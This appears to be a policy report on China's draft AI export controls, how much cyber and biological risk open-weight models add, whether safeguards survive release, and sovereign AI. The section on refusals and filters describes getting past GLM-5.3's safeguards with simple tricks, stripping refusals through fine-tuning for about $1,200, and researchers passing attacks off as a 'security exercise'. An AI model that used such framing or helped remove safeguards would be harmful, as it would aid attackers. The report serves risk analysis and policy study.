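One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register on a commerce ministry website before exporting any listed technology, and must also register exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses a Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

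The form has fields for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. These fit a transaction such as the sale of a solar production line, but a company that publishes weights for anyone to download has no particular recipient or destination and charges nothing. Open release most naturally counts as licensing a technology for use abroad, and at least one developer has treated it that way.

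Registration tells the government what technology is being exported, but on paper it does not require the government's permission. English-language coverage has sometimes blurred this distinction. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes the two developers as having won state approval, based on a post by Yuyuan Tantian on 22 October. MiniMax's own notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, as reported in Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), states more exactly that the company had completed the registration it needed to open-source several models and license them overseas.

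MiniMax's registration covered models it had recently released and others it expected to release. That suggests officials were recording the company's plans rather than testing each finished model for danger. A company may still feel it needs the ministry's goodwill, regardless of what the form requires. Registration also gives officials a chance to object informally, though no such objection has become public.

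Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have been published by early December, so the thresholds and the automatic licence could still change. Meanwhile, the duty to register continues.

### Releases since October

Chinese developers have continued to publish model weights. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CCTV-linked account said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". The clearest test of the draft came on 4 November, during the comment period, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

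K3.1 Pro, like Kimi K3, is above the size limit. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) calls it the largest open-source model in the world, presents China's open models as leading the global open-source ecosystem, and cites industry ministry figures of more than 10 billion downloads. The Communist Party's main newspaper was therefore praising the release of a model that the commerce ministry proposed to restrict. The Party probably would not have celebrated the release if its leaders had privately wanted to prevent it.

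The release also suggests that officials do not interpret the ban on malicious-code technology as covering general models. But Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which weakens this evidence. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 was also available with open weights by early December.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without its weights the day after comments on the draft controls closed. The company normally kept its Max models closed, and the draft would have licensed an open release almost immediately, so the timing is weak evidence that the controls influenced the decision. If the controls were deterring companies from open release, Moonshot should have hesitated as well.

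Seven weeks is a short period to judge from. Companies had probably finished or planned most of these models before October, and officials had good reason to avoid publicly refusing a release while telling foreigners that nothing had changed. A better test will come when a developer wants to publish a model clearly more dangerous than anything already available.

### Misuse, rivals and bargaining

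Jiemian News' *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) raises the question that many Chinese readers had: why would a country that promotes open technology suddenly limit AI exports?

The government justifies these limits mainly by the risk of misuse. The commerce ministry's spokesperson warned that technology for generating malicious code could aid attacks on critical infrastructure, military systems and core government systems, and that it could endanger "the common security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious groups obtained it. The ministry wants to prevent technology from getting out of control and spreading improperly. Its word for "spreading", *kuosan* (扩散), is also the usual Chinese word for nuclear proliferation. *Global Times* quotes Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry portal, who calls the AI listings a new measure against technology proliferation.

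This shows that Chinese officials accept an important part of the Western argument, at least for some tools. But concern about misuse doesn't explain most of the draft. The thresholds for models measure size, computing and rank rather than the harm a model could help someone do. The 12 solar entries have little to do with criminals, although the ministry points to military and space uses. And a terrorist could download a restricted model as soon as its developer received an automatic licence.

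The wish to keep technology from foreign rivals explains more about the controls. Nanfengchuang traces them to Manus, a Chinese startup whose AI agent became famous in the spring of 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. A research institute at Fudan University called this "going overseas by taking a bath", meaning that the company had tried to wash off its Chinese origin. In December Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the planning ministry's investment-security office prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

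The registration rules require a company to register when it transfers ownership of its technology abroad or comes under foreign control, both of which were at issue with Manus. Cui Fan, a trade specialist at a Beijing university, told *Global Times* that updating the catalogue would prevent advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by countries that restrict China's research.

Meta cannot buy Moonshot, but it can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free. The download does not include the training data, the code or the experience of the people who made the model, all of which a rival would need to build the next one and would get by acquiring the company. Beijing can therefore give away finished models and still guard the ability to make them. An unnamed solar executive told *Global Times* that the general approach is to open up mature technology while protecting the most advanced. AI does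 not fit this approach neatly, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in the world when Moonshot released it.

The evidence that China is bargaining with Washington is mostly the draft's timing. It appeared a few weeks after Xi's visit to the United States, which led to an agreement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that the trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that the draft showed how fragile the truce was and that Washington might retaliate. Five days after the draft appeared, the commerce ministry publicly objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry insists that the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. It has revised the catalogue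 several times since 2001, and Manus gave it a reason to do so again that was unrelated to the tariff talks.

Whatever its purpose, the draft gives Beijing bargaining power. Many American startups build on Chinese models and would be worse off if the next versions arrived late or never. The ministry could delay a release by taking longer to grant a licence. Using this power would also hurt Beijing, because refusing even one licence for political reasons would give every government that relies on Chinese weights a reason to doubt the next release.

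## How much danger released weights add, and whether safeguards survive release

American and Chinese officials both defend limits on AI partly by pointing to what criminals could do with it. In 2026, government testers, AI companies and independent researchers repeatedly measured how much published weights add to that danger, mostly for hacking. The results changed within weeks. In July, the strongest open-weight model could not complete a single full attack on the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. By September, a newer open-weight model could complete such attacks almost as often as a closed model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release.

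### Marginal risk

Showing that an open model can help with a crime proves little, because a search engine can help too. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring marginal risk instead, the added harm that NTIA also tried to assess that year. They ask anyone who claims that open weights are dangerous to do six things:

1. say what the threat is and who would carry it out;
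2. establish how much of that harm happens without open models;
3. describe the existing defences against it;
4. show what open models add;
5. judge how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

A model can write fluent fraudulent emails, for example, but scammers were already sending plenty, and spam filters stop many of them whether a person or a model wrote them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the six steps to earlier research on cyberattacks and biological weapons and found it too incomplete to determine how much risk open models added.

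How much danger an open release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Comparing it with a stronger closed model already on sale can understate the danger, because criminals can't use the closed model freely if its safeguards work. Their real alternatives may be an older open model or a stolen account. Comparing each open model only with the last one is also misleading, because a series of small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

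### Hacking ability up to July 2026

Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

The most careful measurement of the gap between open and closed models is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well. The capability gap is the time between the release of the closed model and the release of the open one.

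They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security training, and eight usually need more than ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

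The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking in its time.

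UK AISI estimated from these results that the gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Its staff gave less weight to the figure from simulated networks because they had fewer networks than narrow tasks. They also couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets, a price about 45 times lower may matter more than a few months' difference in skill.

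UK AISI measured the models' skill under favourable conditions. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. However, UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result by a different method. It combined several hacking benchmarks and placed the model level with Opus 4.6, a gap of four months. CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran them on rented servers, as an attacker could.

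The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot published its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access.

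They also used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repaired it, and must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The scoring gives partial credit for steps such as crashing the engine or reading its memory. The top result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the engine run any instructions. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20.

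In July 2026, the best open models were useful to hackers but still much less capable than the best closed models at the hardest tasks.

### What happened when the April models' abilities were due

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability UK AISI had seen since it began testing. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would reach the same level between August and November. UK AISI warned that it could not predict this from its figures, because developers of open models might not match such a large jump.

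Z.ai repeated much of it at the early end of that range. On 14 August the company announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security companies access first. It then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so it needs much less hardware.

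In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview for Anthropic. The House committee chairmen later cited their finding. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports their figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder test with 100 other open-source targets, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

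Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a result, but Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government tester without one, found much the same. It published its results on 30 October, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported them in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 reached the top stage of ExploitBench on 8 of the 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 on none and Claude Opus 4.8 on one. The table compares these scores with earlier ones, as shares of the available points.

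| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Open | 52% | 日本時事新聞, for Japan's institute |
| GLM-5.3, best of three attempts | Open | 61% | 日本時事新聞, for CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 57% | CAISI |

The testers used different settings, so small differences in scores mean little, but the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is too big for the settings to explain. GLM-5.3 was still behind the newest closed models. The top American ones had averaged 76.2% in July (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

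The Japanese institute nearly missed the jump. On 2 October, when GLM-5.3's weights were already public, it described the spread of advanced exploit-writing to open models as limited, based on GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 scored only 4% on the institute's first test of it, and the logs showed that it had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the staff changed how the test passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the score rose to 52%. A poor result may therefore only mean that the tester has not found the right settings, and with open weights, attackers can keep adjusting them for as long as they like.

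In other tests, GLM-5.3 was further behind closed models. It was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, but 6 to 7 months behind closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Since it was released in August, that puts it level with the closed models of January or February, before the April jump. The security company Irregular ran it through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026), but it still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

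These findings are compatible, because Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and the model caught up fastest at closely related work. A whole attack also requires planning, patience and recovery from mistakes, and the model was further behind in these areas. The best estimate is that open models took four or five months to match the April models at writing exploits, and longer to match them at everything else.

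On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* that two closed OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. They succeeded in every completed run, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Open models would reach that level around the middle of 2027 if the gap between open and closed models stayed the same, but it may not.

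### From test scores to real attacks

A high score on ExploitBench does not mean that a model can break into someone's computer. The test runs V8 alone, without the further protections that surround it in a real browser. The flaws are also public, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. Irregular examined this problem in a separate exercise, where GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, memorised code helped the model, sometimes by giving an early clue and sometimes by confirming what it had already found. Irregular has also seen closed models benefit from memorised code.

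An Epoch AI experiment avoids most of these objections. It concerns the patch gap, the time between developers publishing a security fix and users receiving it. During that time, anyone who can read the fix can work out the flaw it corrects. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet shipped. The model had to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer.

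Z.ai's model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The fastest attack took 12 hours. The model could not have memorised the fixes, because Mozilla published them after Z.ai released the weights. It also had to get past Firefox's other protections. Against the most recent versions, it did this by exploiting a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla repaired.

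Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 trying the same approach against Chrome, and it failed. They spent more than that on Firefox in total, mostly on building a realistic test environment and on early trials, so a criminal starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000 for the first attack. But a group that has a working setup can reuse or sell it.

Evidence from actual crime is less precise. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. It said good security practice would have stopped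 nearly all those it had seen.

The timing fits the forecast, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. But the centre's account does not show how many of the attacks depended on open weights, and the resold access suggests that some attackers would have managed without them. The account also does not show criminals using the browser exploits that worried Anthropic and Epoch AI. So far, the harm that open models have visibly added is an increase in ordinary attacks.

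Hardware costs may also protect people less than a Zhipu engineer has suggested. Japan's institute mentions reports that attackers broke into other people's cloud accounts and ran an open-weight model, leaving the victims to pay for the computing.

How much danger released weights add depends on what attackers could get from closed services. The American models in the July comparison ran without their separate filtering programs because the testers wanted to measure skill. Paying customers get a more restricted version. Criminals have still misused closed models, and Anthropic has described hackers using its models to run large parts of an intrusion. Anthropic could report this because it could see what its customers were doing, whereas nobody else can see what someone does with GLM-5.3 on a private server.

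In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe considers this privacy the main change for organised crime. He thinks most criminal groups aren't held back by any one difficult task, such as writing an exploit. They would gain more, he argues, from a private assistant that helps with all their work and lets one person supervise a team of hacking agents as they break into a network, stay there and spread. If Saxe is right, the most advanced exploit tests measure the wrong thing, and open weights were already a substantial danger in June, when GLM-5.2 came out. The British centre describes faster and more persistent attacks, which fits his account better than a sudden change with GLM-5.3.

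### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same weights, and the fairest comparison is again with what they would have had otherwise. Hugging Face had no good substitute for GLM-5.2 when it investigated the break-in of July 2026, because Claude's safeguards had blocked much of the work. In the company's account, which Uren quotes, the model helped staff reconstruct the order of events, identify which passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

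That is one case, at a company whose staff know how to run a large model. A school or small hospital would need someone else to do the work. Moonshot argues that open models will help such places too, because more organisations will be able to inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The argument is reasonable for finding flaws, but organisations also have to fix them, and many are slow even to install fixes that others have made.

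Closed models can also help defenders. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it gave chosen security teams access through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before open models reached a similar level. This is good evidence that a delay of a few months can be useful. Z.ai's two-week delay served the same purpose but left its partners far less time.

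The Firefox experiment shows a drawback to this success, because each published fix can show attackers where to look. A rush of fixes therefore gives more opportunities to anyone with a model like GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, which may be too slow when a model can build an attack in less than two days. Ament and colleagues decline to say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall, and nobody else has good evidence on that either.

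A newsletter published by Lawfare is more confident, predicting that everyone will eventually have a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It argues that trying to keep such models from criminals will fail, and that governments should focus on securing their own and companies' systems. The prediction is plausible given how fast the gap has closed, but securing those systems takes years, so even a short delay has some value.

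### Biology

The evidence of danger is thinner for biological weapons and comes mostly from closed models. The best of it is in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about one in three of the AI group would have.

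This study measures what a model adds beyond a search engine, a comparison that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had found missing. UK AISI's staff also checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory. They found that models' advice on failed experiments was up to 90% better than that of human experts. The study covered only instructions and advice, and did not measure how much AI helps with the rest of making a weapon.

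It also did not compare open with closed models. The same report, using outside data, estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months. If the lag is similar in biology, by mid-2026 open models had reached the level that closed models reached in late 2025. This inference is weaker than the one for hacking, because nobody has tracked open models in biology as UK AISI has for cyberattacks.

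CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it was compared with, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would look dangerous by this measure, even though it might be little use to a terrorist.

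The evidence that open models add danger is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology. Open models clearly help people hack, though how much is disputed. In biology, they probably help novices with the written part of the work, but whether they make an attack more likely is unknown. That uncertainty is less reassuring than it sounds, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

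### Refusals and filters

Nobody can recall published weights, so the risk of releasing them depends largely on whether developers can make a model that stays safe even when people try to misuse it. Most current safeguards can be removed, because users can run the model without its filtering programs and train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

Removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs about $1,200 in computing, according to Vonk, roughly the price of one of Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox.

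Many attackers would not need to remove a released model's safeguards. In tests by Anthropic, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on the protected versions of Claude. Epoch AI's researchers described their attack on Firefox as a security exercise, and no company hosting the model, including Z.ai, refused their requests. They point out that apart from this description, they did exactly what a real attacker would do.

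In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose, such as help with sabotage, but it never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks that mentioned no crime. A security tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit, and a model given only the request cannot tell them apart. The operator of a closed service can check who the customer is, or notice that one account has attacked many companies in a week.

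Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed, and UK AISI has found ways around them in every system it has tested. But they are improving. For some kinds of request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier. As closed models become harder to misuse, criminals gain more from an open model of the same ability, so the marginal risk of open models rises even if the open models do not change.

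### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. A model trained to refuse still contains that knowledge, and removing the refusals makes it accessible again.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and used automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. The filtered models knew much less about such threats but performed as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

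This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive release, but the models were tiny by 2026 standards, and a larger one might work out from general biology what the filters had removed. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the request or through a search tool. An attacker would first have to find the right documents, which is a real obstacle for a novice but a small one for a trained biologist. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so the method cannot fix models that are already public.

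Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking in a full-scale model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and practice exercises, but kept general programming. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar model without these measures.

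The reduction was modest. The model failed about twice as often but still succeeded four times out of five. It also remained far better than its predecessor, which scored 33% according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Over the two releases, general progress in programming added much more hacking skill than the filtering removed.

The subject probably explains the difference from the biology result. Knowledge of how to handle a particular virus is fairly separate from the rest of what a model learns, so a developer can remove it without damaging the model's other abilities. Hacking is mostly programming and reasoning about how programs fail, which are abilities that customers pay for. Removing everything useful to a hacker would leave a model that is poor at programming and a poor tool for defenders.

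Moonshot's figures also describe the model as the company built it. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models to see whether the knowledge would return. A similar test of K3.1 Pro would show whether a few weeks of extra training restores the missing ten points. The extra training seems likely to restore them, because hacking exercises are public and a model that programs well should learn from them quickly.

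### Testing for the worst case

A developer can also run such an attack before release and use the result to decide whether to publish. OpenAI did so in 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how researchers there trained the model to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles, with tools for writing and running code.

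The resulting model was weaker in both fields than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already rated below its threshold for high danger. It was, at most, slightly better in biology than the open models of the time. OpenAI published the weights that August, partly because of these findings.

The method is still good because it measures what an attacker could get from the model rather than how the model behaves at its best. But OpenAI's reassuring result depended on its baseline. In 2025 an open model that trailed the best closed ones could still be fairly harmless, because the closed ones were not very dangerous either. GLM-5.3 can break into Firefox even though it also trails the best closed models.

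Moonshot uses a similar baseline today. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and closed models set that frontier. OpenAI's newest models can now break into UK AISI's hardest network, so Moonshot could publish a model that is far better at hacking than K3.1 Pro and still meet its aim.

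## Whether open weights make other countries more independent

Chinese officials say that open release brings other countries inclusion and resilience. If so, governments outside the United States and China have a reason to accept some of the added hacking risk.

A country can depend on foreign AI in three ways: on a service that someone abroad could shut off at any time, on future versions of the model, and on the hardware that runs it. Open weights remove the dependence on the service if the country runs the model itself. The country still depends on a foreign developer for the next version and on foreign chips, although the smaller open models need very few of them.

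### What governments have built

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the US and China fund to become more self-reliant. Its report *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts one such project at the start of 2023 and 184 by mid-2026, in 67 countries. About a third involve building or adapting a model. Most of these governments cannot afford to train a competitive model from scratch, so they usually fine-tune an open one on local text.

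Singapore's SEA-LION models, among the best documented examples, are part of a S$70 million national programme and handle Southeast Asian languages that foreign developers cover poorly. In November 2025 the programme released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. According to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025), Alibaba had trained the original on 36 trillion tokens, and the Singaporean version needed only another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. That text made up about 0.3% of the total, which helps explain how a small country could afford the project. According to Lawfare, Taiwan spent $7.4 million on TAIDE, a family of models that it built on Meta's Llama.

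The models' benefits are harder to judge. When a member of parliament asked for performance metrics, Singapore's digital ministry gave no figures. It replied that the central bank and the Indonesian company GoTo had built applications on the national models, and that local engineers had learned to build and adapt such systems (MDDI, 2026).

Of the 25 national model projects that disclose their base model, 14 used Llama, an American model, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by Pablo Chavez, who helped compile CNAS's index, lists Chile's Latam-GPT, Greece's Krikri, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM among them. Poland and Bulgaria used models from Mistral, a French company. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates used Qwen, a Chinese model. Outside government, researchers at McGill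 University in Montreal trained a Qwen model further on 20 African languages.

China's lead in downloads has therefore not yet produced a lead in national projects. One likely reason is that many of these projects began when Llama was the obvious choice. Before 2025, only Singapore's project used Qwen, and then governments added about one Qwen project a quarter. The number of projects using Llama was 14 in Chavez's January 2026 figures and still 14 in June. These numbers are small, but they suggest that new projects are using other models.

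### A copy that keeps running

In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, which gave other governments a concrete reason to worry about relying on foreign AI services. Five days later, researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on AI sovereignty. Their memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (Stanford FSI), reports that other countries reacted mainly with alarm at an American "kill switch", even though the episode had also drawn attention to dangerous AI abilities.

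The directive could not affect weights stored on a ministry's own machines. Even Sharma, who thinks China is using free models to create dependence, accepts that a country can keep the weights forever.

Running a model locally also protects data. Under a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, American authorities can make American companies hand over data stored anywhere in the world, and Chatham House finds growing concern about this among US allies. The Swiss canton of Ticino wanted to translate confidential documents, so it fine-tuned Apertus, an open model that Switzerland had trained from scratch. Apertus is much less capable than the best models, but CNAS reports that Ticino's version did this job better than Meta's Llama Scout.

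Only users who hold the weights get these benefits, and many users of open models do not hold them. Meinhardt and colleagues expect many people to use the developers' own apps and online services, which may send their data to China. Huawei sells access to DeepSeek's models through its cloud in South Africa. A customer there depends on Huawei from day to day, much as a Claude customer depends on Anthropic, but could take the same weights to another host. Only Anthropic and its partners can offer Claude.

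Moving a model or running it domestically takes skilled staff. Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Poorer countries are unlikely to find hiring easier.

### Chips

About 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. Countries that avoid foreign models still use Nvidia's chips. A South Korean group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model, from scratch on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips over about 73 days. CNAS concludes that a country building data centres to escape American cloud companies only shifts its dependence to another American product.

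Still, owning foreign chips is safer than renting a foreign service. A chip keeps working after its maker stops selling to the country, so an embargo would stop the country from adding chips and eventually from replacing old ones, but it would not immediately shut down existing systems. A government that rents chips in a foreign company's cloud does not have this protection.

The amount of hardware needed depends on the model. Singapore's version of Qwen can run on a consumer laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025). If compression reduces each weight to half a byte, its 32 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, while Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion would take up 1,400 gigabytes. A rural clinic could run the Singaporean model offline, but Kimi K3 needs a data centre. Even modest computing power is scarce in many places.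 A new shared facility at the University of Cape Town, with a grant of about $4.2 million, is meant to serve about 100 researchers in its first year.

Hardware can also give a foreign government influence over which model a country uses. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips. Sharma recounts that Malaysia retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Washington could object to the chips even though nobody could have taken DeepSeek's weights away from Malaysia.

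### The next version

A downloaded model will work as well in five years as it does today, which is enough for some jobs but not others. A model that translates documents well will still be useful, but one that looks for software flaws becomes a poor defence once attackers have a better model. The Stanford FSI memo says it is critical to distinguish work that needs the frontier from work that "good enough" AI can do, and that governments have often not settled which is which.

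Chile can keep using the Llama model behind Latam-GPT, but Meta may not release an open successor. In 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the company's new model, Muse Spark, was unsuitable for open release in its current form. Consensus Drift reports that Meta's tests had put the model's biological and chemical abilities above the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards. Many safety researchers would welcome the decision not to release it openly, but it left the governments that had built on Llama without an obvious next step. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed matters less to these governments because national projects mostly use smaller models, which Alibaba still plans to publish.

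China's draft export controls of October 2026 would add a political risk. Countries could keep using the copies they already have, but their access to later models would depend on Beijing's goodwill.

The draft also fits poorly with China's talk of resilience. It targets technology on servers abroad rather than online services, a distinction that *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) stresses. Beijing would therefore regulate foreign users who install a model themselves, although this makes them more independent than using an online service. This makes little difference while developers publish their best models. If they stopped, a foreign bank might find it easier to subscribe to a Chinese service than to install the model on its own servers.

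Licences can also tighten from one version to the next. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Kimi K2's licence required attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Kimi K3's requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. This change would probably not affect a ministry running the model for its own staff, but it might affect a national cloud company that wanted to offer the model to the whole country.

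The main ways of getting AI leave a country dependent on foreigners to different degrees:

| Source of the AI | Can a foreign company stop it at once? | Who makes the next version? | Whose chips does it need? |
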